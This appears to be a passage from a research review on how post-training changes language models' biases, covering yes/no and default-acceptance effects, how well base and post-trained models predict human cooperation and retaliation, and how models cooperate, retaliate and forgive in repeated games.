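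Chatbot training doesn't always bias models toward "no". Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 moral dilemmas, varying the wording, option order and option labels. The bias score runs from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning did have a strong "no" bias, scoring −0.91. Most of that came from a bias toward the word "no" itself (−0.70), and the rest from a preference for the option printed last (−0.21).

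GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, scored only −0.08. But when the labels A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it leaned by +0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed, whether that was to approve or to oppose. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned the same way. All of these models had been trained as assistants, so their biases must depend on the details of that training or on the base models.

The lean toward "no" also depends on the language. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) turned questions about legal texts from a choice between two labels into yes/no questions. In English, this made five released models choose the answer equivalent to "no" 31% to 203% more often. Four of the five did so even when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" means agreement. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. If chatbot training had taught a general reluctance to approve,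 it should have appeared in all three languages, and "do you disagree" should have drawn more "yes" answers.

### Matched pairs on saying "yes"

People in surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a habit called acquiescence. Several teams have looked for it in base models and their post-trained versions. None used moral dilemmas, but their results make it harder to extend Study 4's findings to yes/no questions in general.

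In the oldest comparison, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested base and chat versions of Llama 2 at three sizes. They reworded 176 survey questions to invite agreement ("Wouldn't you agree that...") and switched 40 others between asking about allowing something and asking about forbidding it. Both changes shifted the base models' answers more than the chat models' answers.

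The base models were not imitating people, however. Inviting agreement moved the smallest base model 2 points and the largest 7 points toward "yes", but moved the middle one 12 points toward "no". Switching a question's wording between allowing and forbidding shifted the base models' answers by 42 to 60 points in the opposite direction from people's. The chat models were not steadier in general, because misspelled words, which people ignore, usually affected them more than they affected the base models.

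*Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova) tests models on yes-no questions with right answers, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so the paper measures bias as the share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers. A model that says "yes" 60% of the time scores 0.2. Across eight matched pairs from four families, the instruction-tuned models were less biased by 0.04 to 0.17 on average, depending on the questions and the prompt. Within each family, base and tuned models were biased in the same direction on a given test. The direction therefore seems to come from pretraining, and post-training weakened the bias.

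This need not contradict Study 4. A tuned model that is more confident in the right answer to a question about iguanas will be less swayed by a bias toward "yes" or "no". A moral dilemma has no agreed answer, so the same bias can determine the model's response.

A third result fits neither pattern. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had the base and instruct versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B judge 327 research proposals that experts had already rated. The base model recognized 19.0% of the weak proposals as weak and the instruct model 19.2%, while both recognized over 92% of the strong ones. Training to please users does not seem to explain this leniency, since the base model was just as lenient. A more aggressive prompt made both models harsh, with the instruct model recognizing 17.2% of the strong proposals and the base model only 3.4%. As with Qwen2.5, the base model may already have picked up some of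 an assistant's habits in pretraining.

### Preselected numbers

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested default acceptance directly. Seven post-trained models played two four-player games, each with a single decision.

In the extraction game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, and each token is worth less as the group takes more. The group does best if each player takes about 11.5 tokens, but self-interested players end up taking about 18 each. In the contribution game, each player puts in between 0 and 30 tokens, and the group needs a total of 60, which makes a fair share 15. If the group reaches that total, it gets a public good and the players recover their contributions. Otherwise they lose what they put in.

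The researchers added a line that filled in the model's decision, followed by a sentence explaining that it could choose another number. They measured the effect as net pull:

$$\text{net pull} = P(d \mid \text{default } d \text{ shown}) - P(d \mid \text{no default shown})$$

If a model chooses 18 with probability 0.10 when the form is empty and 0.60 when 18 is already filled in, the net pull is the difference, 0.50. A net pull of zero means that filling in a value did not change the model's probability of choosing it, and a negative net pull means that filling it in lowered that probability.

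The table gives the four explanatory sentences, with 26 as the example, and the average net pull in each game.

| Explanatory sentence | Extraction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 |
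| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 |

All four wordings leave the model equally free to depart from the default. The third, which stresses that freedom most, had the weakest effect in both games, and it reduced the influence of cooperative defaults as much as greedy ones. The researchers conclude that a default's strength depends more on its wording than on which model is used.

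That holds better for the extraction game than for the contribution game. With the first sentence, the average pull in the contribution game was 0.96 for Llama 3.3, 0.04 for GPT-5.4 and zero for Gemma 4. These differences are far larger than those between the averages for the four sentences. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 did respond to defaults in the extraction game, where both had average pulls above 0.6.

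Individual results show how much the two factors depend on each other. The next table gives the probability that a model took the filled-in number in the extraction game, with the sentences in the same order as before.

| Model and default | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, default 26 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, default 26 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
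| Llama 3.3, default 26 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3, default 18 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The game gives no reason to take the default of 26. GPT-5.1 took it regardless of the wording, Qwen's choice changed with the wording, and Llama always refused it. Yet Llama readily took a default of 18 unless the wording stressed its freedom to choose. An audit that tested only one wording and one default could therefore classify Llama as either completely compliant or completely resistant.

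Defaults also had a larger effect when they differed from the number the model already chose most often. In the extraction game, these defaults raised the probability of choosing that default by an average of 0.59, compared with 0.25 for defaults that matched the model's usual choice. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a model that already chooses 18 with probability 0.80 can increase that probability by at most 0.20, while one that never chooses 26 can increase it by up to 1.

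### Agents and people in the same game

People tend to accept defaults, for example in organ donation. To compare language models with people, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) used a game that people had already played in an earlier experiment. The player picks one of two or five baskets of prizes. The contents are hidden in a table, and revealing each cell uses up points. In half of the games, the player can first accept or decline a default, which is the basket with the most prizes, ignoring their different values.

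People chose that basket in 51% of games when it was not the default and in 88% when it was. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it in 33% and 99%, so the default raised the model's rate by 66 points and people's by 37. Models remained more sensitive to defaults than people were, even when asked to reason first or shown examples of human play.

The gap in baselines explains much of this difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always picked a basket without revealing anything. If games with two and five baskets were equally common, picking at random would select the default basket 35% of the time, so the model was close to guessing when it wasn't offered a default. When it was offered one, its acceptance rate was only 11 percentage points above the human rate.

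Accepting the default was also a good strategy. People earned about 161 points without the default and 175 with it. GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku all earned exactly 179.54 points with it, which suggests that they accepted it every time. The best possible play earns about 184. These agents were easy to steer, but in this game that helped them earn more than people did. A default that served the seller instead of the buyer would be a harder test of whether they accept defaults too readily.

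### Instruction, advice or continuation

A model can treat a filled-in value in at least three ways, and each points to a different origin.

A model may treat a default value as an instruction from whoever runs the system. SFT rewards following instructions, so if this explanation is right, post-training may create or amplify the habit of accepting defaults. Defaults that sound official should then have the strongest effect. In the extraction game, the system's suggestion did have a stronger effect than the neutral sentence, but in the contribution game its effect was weaker.

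People also often treat a default as advice, assuming that whoever set it had a reason. A base model could learn this from pretraining text, which contains many recommended settings that are sensible to keep, and preference training could strengthen it. If models treat defaults as advice, they should accept plausible ones and refuse odd ones, as Llama 3.3 did with 18 and 26.

Or the value may simply be a likely continuation. The prompt already gives the model's extraction as 26, which makes 26 more probable through the contextual entrainment that Niu and colleagues found in both base and instruct models. The habit would then come from pretraining and have little to do with defaults. Entrainment can't be the whole explanation, because the second, third and fourth sentences each repeat the number once more, yet the third had a much weaker effect. But it may explain why the first sentence, which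 doesn't repeat the number, had less effect than the second in the extraction game.

Net pull can't separate these readings because the comparison prompt has no default line, so it never gives the number as the model's choice. Merely mentioning an option had a large effect in the tests by Yao and colleagues. A better control would include 26 in the prompt in an unrelated role, such as the form's number.

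The origin of default acceptance is less well tested than that of conformity or deference. Montero-Porras et al. and Cherep et al. tested only post-trained models, and no one seems to have run a dedicated test of preselected options on a matched pair. Such a test could use the 32 everyday decisions in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), which were written to measure the pull of defaults and status quo bias, the related preference for leaving things as they are. Status quo bias is also one of the many biases tested in experiments that swap fine-tuning data between models.

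*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) offers an indirect hint from Olmo-3-7B, which has a public checkpoint after each training stage. When the model favored one answer to an open request, such as naming the monarch when asked for a random butterfly, the researchers checked whether the favorite survived rewording. Most favorites that survived were already present after pretraining, while wording-dependent ones became more common at every later stage. A model's tendency to accept a default also depends heavily on wording, so it might grow in the same way. The comparison may not hold, though, because the model picks its own favorites, while someone else sets the default.

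## Which models better predict human cooperation and retaliation

Researchers have compared base and post-trained models far more widely on cooperation and retaliation than on defaults. The largest comparison gives models records of games that people played and measures how well they predict each person's next move. After the first round of a game, base models usually predict people better than their post-trained versions do.

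### How a record becomes a prediction

The experimenter cuts the record of a game at a point where a person had to decide, and ends the text with the start of an answer, such as an open data field labeled "decision". As in the Asch-like test described earlier, the experimenter reads the model's next-word probabilities and rescales those for the available moves to add up to 1, which gives the predicted chance of each move. The experimenter then correlates many such predictions with what people did, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no linear relation between the predictions and people's choices.

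*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) applied this method to 120 matched pairs of open models and 10,050 human decisions. (Eilam Shapira is not the Shapira who analyzed sycophancy with Benadè and Procaccia.) For each kind of game, the model with the higher correlation won the comparison within its pair.

| Game | What the person decides | Decisions | Base wins | Post-trained wins |
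|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a split of a sum that loses value each round | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy from a seller who may lie about quality | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, reject it or deal with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | Which of two moves to make, ten times in a row | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

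The matrix games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to pick the same option but each prefers a different one.

Base models predicted human choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons (91%). Testing 120 pairs of models on four kinds of game gave 480 possible comparisons, but the researchers excluded those where either model put less than 80% of its probability on the words for moves, or where neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. Without these filters, base models did better in 380 of the 480 comparisons (79%).

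The comparisons are not independent, because Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 and some pairs share a model. The paper's very small p-values therefore overstate the certainty. Still, base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families.

The difference within a pair can be large. In bargaining, the predictions of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.45 with people's choices, while the instruct version's had almost none (−0.03). But even the base models are far from accurate. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in people's choices, and only four pairs, all in the matrix games, included a model that reached 0.5.

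In the main comparison, base models read plain text and post-trained models read their usual chat format, and base models won about ten comparisons in eleven. When both read the same format, base models won about five in six (5.0 to 1 in plain text and 5.3 to 1 in the chat format), so the difference in format may explain a small part of the gap.

An assistant might also misunderstand the task and give the move it would choose itself. The researchers therefore tried a prompt that explicitly asks the model to predict what a participant decided. With this prompt, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. Across ten wordings, including some that describe the player as selfish or emotional, they won 959 of 1,003.

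### Where post-trained models predict better

The result reverses when there is no history to go on.

| Test | Base wins | Post-trained wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, round one | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, round one | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, round one | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
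| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The one-shot test used 2,416 two-player games and about 93,000 human decisions. Post-trained models won by 4.1 to 1 overall and led in all 12 types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma. The lottery test used 1,001 choices between two gambles, with no other player. Post-trained models won that test by 2.2 to 1.

In these two tests, the models had to predict what share of people chose an option rather than what one person chose, and that difference alone could change which model does better. The first-round results avoid this problem because they come from the same records and use the same measure as the later rounds. However, the first-round lead is clear only in bargaining, while the leads in negotiation and persuasion are small enough to be due to chance.

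Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to a normative bias. They think post-training teaches models to predict how people should act, because it rewards answers that raters approve of, and few raters would endorse bluffing or revenge. They argue that people stay closer to the norm in one-shot games, where there are no earlier rounds to react to. People's choices in those games had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither player can gain by switching strategy alone. The average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.41 for post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for base models' predictions.

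In this explanation, "normative" refers to two different standards. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, while raters would probably call cooperation fair, so a model can't move toward both. The one-shot results support a shift toward textbook game theory, but they don't show that the models expect people to be kind.

The reversal does rule out one simple explanation. If post-training had just damaged the models, they should have predicted people worse in every test.

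### One game, move by move

The human data for the matrix games come from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025). In its prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the other player earns nothing.

Suppose a person and their partner both cooperate in round one. In round two the person cooperates again, but the partner defects and the person earns nothing. Both defect in round three. The partner cooperates again in round four, but the person keeps defecting through round five.

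The table gives the chance of cooperation that three imaginary models predict before each move. The first model uses the average human rates from Backhaus and Breitmoser's reanalysis. The second predicts that people will forgive. The third takes the first model's predictions and moves each one halfway to 100%.

| Round | What happened just before | Person's move | Uses human rates | Expects forgiveness | Too optimistic |
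|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both cooperated | Cooperates | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Only the partner defected | Defects | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 4 | Both defected | Defects | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 5 | Only the person defected | Defects | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Correlation with the moves | | | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The first two models make the same predictions until the partner defects, so their predictions would not differ in a one-shot game. Only a model that assigns high probability to retaliation predicts the rest of this game well.

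The optimistic model scores as high as the first, although it predicts cooperation 70% of the time on average and the person cooperated in only one of the four rounds. The scores are correlations, so they don't change when an error shifts or shrinks all predictions alike. A general tendency to overestimate cooperation therefore can't explain the low scores of post-trained models. These models must be worse at identifying which histories lead to cooperation.

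It is less certain whether post-trained models mispredict people specifically after a defection. Shapira and colleagues calculated one correlation for the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes together, so the 81 wins don't directly measure retaliation. The base models' lead was also smallest in these games. The median difference in correlation grew from 0.04 in the smallest models to 0.11 in the largest, compared with 0.22 to 0.36 in bargaining.

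### Norms, context or copying

Post-trained models might make less use of what is in the prompt. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found in three model families that post-training helps bring out a model's existing knowledge but reduces its in-context steerability, the paper's term for how well examples in the prompt can override the model's expectations. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that stronger training pressure is associated with a greater loss of this steerability.

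A model with this weakness would do worst when it has a long record to learn from, and would be at no disadvantage in round one. The normative bias would produce the same pattern, but this weakness has nothing to do with approval or revenge. To separate the two explanations, researchers need records of people's behavior in tasks that involve no partner.

Base models may also predict better because they copy earlier moves. Once two players start defecting against each other, they often continue round after round, and a model that just continues the sequence will predict most of those moves correctly. Scoring only the rounds where a person changes their move would remove this advantage, as would comparing the model with a simple rule such as "the person repeats their last move".

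### The same loss outside games

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, provide records of the kind needed. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from hundreds of behavioral experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. The experiments range from gambling and memory tests to moral dilemmas and economic games. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, and the model predicts every response from everything before it. The score is the average negative log-likelihood,

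$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(\text{response}_i \mid \text{transcript so far})$$

where *N* is the number of responses and a lower score means better prediction. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% for the response that the person gave.

Base models predicted human behavior better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, but the differences were small. Binz and colleagues report them as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average difference was 0.11 for instruct models and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. Post-trained models did even worse in their own chat format, so testing them in plain text did not put them at an unfair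 disadvantage.

The gap between base and instruct models has grown in newer generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues suggest that newer post-training methods move models further from people. But the base models also became better at predicting people, so part of the growth may come from instruct models not improving as much.

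The measure heavily penalizes overconfidence. Suppose 70% of people choose option A. A model that gives A a probability of 0.70 scores 0.61, and one that gives it 0.99 scores 1.39 (lower is better), although both favor the more popular option. If post-training only made models more confident, their top choice would still match people's responses as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often in experiments with a fixed set of options, so overconfidence can't fully explain the post-trained models' worse scores.

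The loss appeared in every area of psychology that they examined and was largest in language and reasoning tasks. It also appeared in choices between gambles, where Shapira and colleagues had found that post-trained models predict better. The results probably conflict because Shapira and colleagues presented each lottery alone, whereas a Psych-201 transcript also contains the same person's earlier choices. If so, base models predict better when given a person's earlier choices, even when there is nobody to retaliate against. A general tendency of post-trained models to make less use of context would explain this better than a specific weakness in predicting retaliation.

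### Training on human choices

Further training can make a model better at predicting people. The model from *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), which Cheung and colleagues used as a comparison for omission bias, was fine-tuned on transcripts of psychology experiments. In the Psych-201 tests, this training improved its predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not seen. So the harm from assistant training comes from what it teaches, not from fine-tuning itself.

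A leading assistant can predict people's choices better than Centaur, an older model trained on human choices. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on several kinds of behavioral data, including games with more than one round. Given a person's earlier moves on a scale from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 5 missed the next one by 17.7 points on average, and Centaur missed it by 23.3. The benchmark included no base models, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a base model predicts better than the assistant built from it.

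The assistants' predictions varied less than people's actual responses. Among the top general-purpose models, the spread of predictions was 53% to 70% of the spread in human responses, compared with 93% for Centaur. Best guesses about individuals tend to vary less than the individuals do, so the narrower spread is not necessarily a sign of poor understanding. But a simulated population with so little variety may contain too few people who always or never retaliate.

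### Giving a base model a life story

A base model can also simulate a whole group of people. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) generated many different backstories by repeatedly giving a base model interview questions about a person's life. They matched each participant in four earlier experiments with the backstory closest in age, political party and other traits. They then gave the base model that backstory, followed by the instructions the participant had read.

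Two of the experiments used the dictator game, in which one player divides $10 with another. The other two used a trust game, in which the amount sent triples before it reaches the receiver, who may return some of it. Players knew which political party the other person supported. The table shows how much more they gave to supporters of their own party, in dollars except for the 2015 trust game, which used raffle tickets.

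| Experiment | People | Base model with backstory | With year and reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, 2014 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Dictator game, 2019 | 2.40 | 1.14 | 2.38 |
| Trust game, 2015 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Trust game, 2019 | 1.94 | 1.12 | 1.75 |

The close match in the last column required adding the year of the experiment and repeated reminders of the character's identity. With the backstory alone, Mistral-Small, the base model in this test, showed a much weaker preference for its own party. Although the gap between parties matched closely, the simulated players in the 2014 dictator game gave members of both parties roughly 60 to 80 cents more than people did.

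Moon and colleagues used the simulation to combine the wording of one experiment with the year of another. In the dictator game, the 2019 wording, which ended with the recipient's party in capital letters, widened the party gap by 1.18. Changing the year from 2014 to 2019 widened it by 0.40. The researchers who ran the 2019 experiment had suspected that growing hostility between the parties caused the difference, but the simulation suggests that the wording mattered more. Nobody has tested these combinations with people, so this remains a prediction.

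The results support the imitation account in one respect, since how generously a base model shares depends on whom it is imitating. The games could not measure retaliation, because every player moved only once. Moon and colleagues did not run instruct models in these games. Their case against using instruct models rests partly on the finding that they predict Reddit text considerably worse than base models do.

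### Whom the people were playing

In the repeated games that Shapira and colleagues used, every participant played against a language model. In bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, the screen gave the opponent a name such as Alice and did not reveal that it was a model. Akata and colleagues told their 195 participants that they would face either a person or an artificial agent, and asked them afterwards which it had been. People who suspect that their opponent is a machine may punish it more quickly, or may not punish it at all.

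The opponent's behavior also limits what these games can show. In Akata and colleagues' tests with scripted partners, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection. People playing against such a partner have good reason to keep defecting, since cooperating earns nothing and defecting earns 5 points. They also get few chances to forgive, because that requires a partner who defects and then returns to cooperation. Mutual cooperation was slightly more common in one group, which played a version of GPT-4 that first predicted the person's move. It is not yet known whether base models would keep their lead on games between people, or whether they predict forgiveness as well as they predict retaliation.

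### From prediction to habit

An assistant can predict a habit without having it. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play the Battle of the Sexes with a partner who alternated between the two options, as people often do to be fair. GPT-4 correctly predicted the partner's next move from round five onward. But in its own play, it kept picking the option it preferred and failed to coordinate half the time. An assistant that predicts human retaliation poorly might still retaliate often when it plays.

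Predicting a person's move and making a move are closer in a base model. It only continues text, so the probability it gives to "defect" as a person's next move is also the probability that it would write that move. But when the model plays a whole game, its own earlier moves replace the person's in the record, and small errors can lead it into situations that people rarely reach. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes a test in which Centaur worked from its own earlier choices in a learning task. It reproduced the range of human strategies, from careful planning to repeating whatever had just been rewarded, though the task had no second player.

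A good prediction also doesn't show how the model arrived at it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behavior without cognition, since the same method could fit data from any source, human or not. A base model could predict retaliation because it represents a wronged player who wants to get even, or because one "defect" tends to follow another in the record.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that pretraining gives a model information about how people respond to one another over repeated rounds, and that post-training makes the model rely less on that information when it predicts what they will do. It does not show that models inherit retaliation, because none of these comparisons measured how often an assistant retaliates against its own partner. The five verdicts set out earlier apply to a model's own conduct, not to its predictions about people.

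## How the models themselves cooperate, retaliate and forgive

Researchers have also let models play repeated games themselves. Most of these experiments use only released assistants, but in one recent experiment, base models and their post-trained versions played the same games. The post-trained models cooperated less than the base models.

### Two rates that describe a player

Two rates roughly describe a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma: how often it cooperates after its partner cooperates, and how often it cooperates after its partner defects. The second is its forgiveness rate. If it instead defects after its partner defects, it is retaliating.

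| Strategy | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | 100% | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% |
| Unconditional defection | 0% | 0% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% |

The two rates can't identify every strategy. Grim trigger cooperates until its partner first defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Like tit-for-tat, it never cooperates right after its partner defects. To tell the two strategies apart, an experimenter needs a partner who defects and then returns to cooperation.

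In tests by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 could look vindictive, forgiving or exploitative, depending on what they told it about its partner. When they told it nothing, it never cooperated again after the partner defected once, even though the partner cooperated from then on. This result held when they changed the order of the options, their labels and the currency. When they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round three. When they told it that the partner would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected in every round, which earns the most points.

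*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) paired models with partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Over 100 rounds, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving as long as the partner defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the partner always cooperated. This is not evidence of a grudge, because a player can't influence a random partner and so earns the most by always defecting.

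### Twenty-five released models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 25 assistants from seven developers. Its ten cooperation games included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Models were told in advance how many rounds they would play, usually ten, and chose between actions with neutral labels such as J and F.

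With the same prompts, cooperation ranged from 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% in Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | All rounds | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
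| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

All the models except Llama 3.3 cooperated more often after cooperation than after defection. None came close to cooperating unconditionally, since even the most forgiving, Ministral 14B, cooperated after 24.1% of defections.

Affonso classes the Claude models as strict reciprocators, close to tit-for-tat, and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders, because the Gemini 3 models forgave fewer than 3% of defections. But an exact tit-for-tat player forgives no defections, so Gemini 3 Flash is closer to tit-for-tat than Claude is on this measure. To show that a model holds grudges, a study would need to count separately how often it defects after its partner has returned to cooperation.

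Pooling ten games can also make players look reciprocal when they aren't. Suppose two players always cooperate in a mild version of the dilemma and always defect in a harsh one, without ever reacting to each other. Their pooled cooperation rates would be 100% after cooperation and 0% after defection, the same as tit-for-tat.

The two extremes, 1.5% and 71.5%, also come from different tests. Sixteen mostly inexpensive models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another and scripted strategies, with five games per pairing. Nine stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only scripted strategies, once each. Opus's partner had cooperated in the previous round for 72% of Opus's moves, compared with 31% for GPT-5 Nano, whose own defections probably made its partners less cooperative. If Opus kept its two rates but faced GPT-5 Nano's partners, it would cooperate in about 32% of rounds. GPT-5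 Nano would still cooperate in fewer than 2% with Opus's partners. So GPT-5 Nano defects almost regardless of its partner, while Opus's high figure depends heavily on the partners it met.

The last round shows whether a model plans for the end of the game, because nobody can punish a defection after it. People cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1% in round nine to zero in round ten, and GPT-4.1's fell from 47.1% to 1.5%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate stayed level, at 55.6% and then 56.9%.

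Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may just not reason backwards from the final round. Tit-for-tat would produce the same pattern, because it ignores the round number. Opus forgave only 4.5% of defections, which fits a rule of reciprocity better than a commitment to cooperation.

### Partners who exploit

An extortionate partner, who cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile, is a harsher test. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five open models play 30-round games with scripted partners, some extortionate and some generous. The tougher extortionist defects in the first round, never cooperates after the model defects, and cooperates only 54% to 69% of the time after the model cooperates. The generous partners always return cooperation and forgive some defections.

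The first column of figures below shows how much more each model cooperated with generous partners than with extortionate ones. The second shows how much less it cooperated after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. Both are in percentage points.

| Model | Type | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +53 | +93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +33 | +47 |
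| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +2 | +9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruct | +7 | +14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | −12 | −28 |

On average, the reasoning models cooperated 29 points more with generous partners, while the instruct models cooperated 3 points less. Jung and colleagues call the instruct models' behavior passive compliance. But the comparison covers five models, mostly from different families, and Olmo's reasoning model adjusted less than Gemma's instruct model. The gap may therefore come from differences between the families as much as from the type of training.

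Failing to retaliate isn't necessarily a mistake here. Based on the tougher extortionist's published probabilities, a model that always cooperates with it earns about 1.9 points per round in the long run, while the extortionist earns about 3.7. A model that always defects earns about 1. Retaliating against the extortionist therefore lowers a model's score, though people in earlier experiments did it anyway. The test is better at showing whether a model plays like people than whether it plays well.

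The instruct models could use information about a partner. In single-round games, their cooperation rate was 37 points higher with strangers who had a good record than with strangers who had a bad one. For reasoning models, the difference was 53 points.

Jung and colleagues also added a reminder that the best move in one round may not lead to the highest total score. With the reminder, Qwen3's adjustment to its partners grew from 53 to 80 points, while Llama's hardly changed. The reminder may have affected Qwen3 because, without it, the model's written reasoning often treated the partner's next move as a fixed probability, which makes defection the better choice in any single round, and overlooked how Qwen3's own move would affect later rounds.

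### Fixed and changing partners

People cooperate more when they keep the same partner. In a 100-round experiment published in 2022, they cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and in 28.5% with changing partners. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared these figures with the play of five small open models under the same payoffs.

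None of the models showed a drop of that size. Qwen2.5-7B cooperated in every round, whether its partner stayed the same or changed. Gemma 7B's cooperation rate fell from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing partners. Llama-3.1-8B and Microsoft's Phi-mini cooperated more when partners changed, with Phi-mini's rate rising from 28% to 50%.

These figures are weak evidence of a fixed tendency to cooperate. The researchers ran each model only once per condition. The cooperative option was always B, for blue, and always came first, so a model that favored the first option would look like a perfect cooperator. In the condition with changing partners, the model actually faced a single agent without a memory and only read in the prompt that its partner would change. Gao and Raffo did not calculate how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected,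 so we can't tell whether even Qwen's 100% with a fixed partner reflects tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation.

### Whether post-training explains the differences

Affonso attributes the models' shared skill at competitive games to pretraining, and their differences in cooperation to each developer's post-training, arguing that developers pretrain on similar logical and mathematical text but align their models in different ways. But the models also differ in pretraining data and size, and the experiment included no base models. Affonso acknowledges that observational data cannot identify the cause.

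The developer also predicts cooperation less well than the study's summary suggests. Based on the published rates, it accounts for about 40% of the variation among the 25 models, but grouping the models at random into sets of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Cooperation rates for OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%. Across successive releases, cooperation fell from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models. A new release can change both pretraining and post-training, so these trends can't separate their effects.

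Comparing DeepSeek V3 and R1 comes closer to testing the effect of post-training, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. V3 forgave 8.8% of defections and R1 forgave 22.8%. Different post-training can probably change how forgiving a model is, then, but this comparison doesn't show how often the base model would have forgiven.

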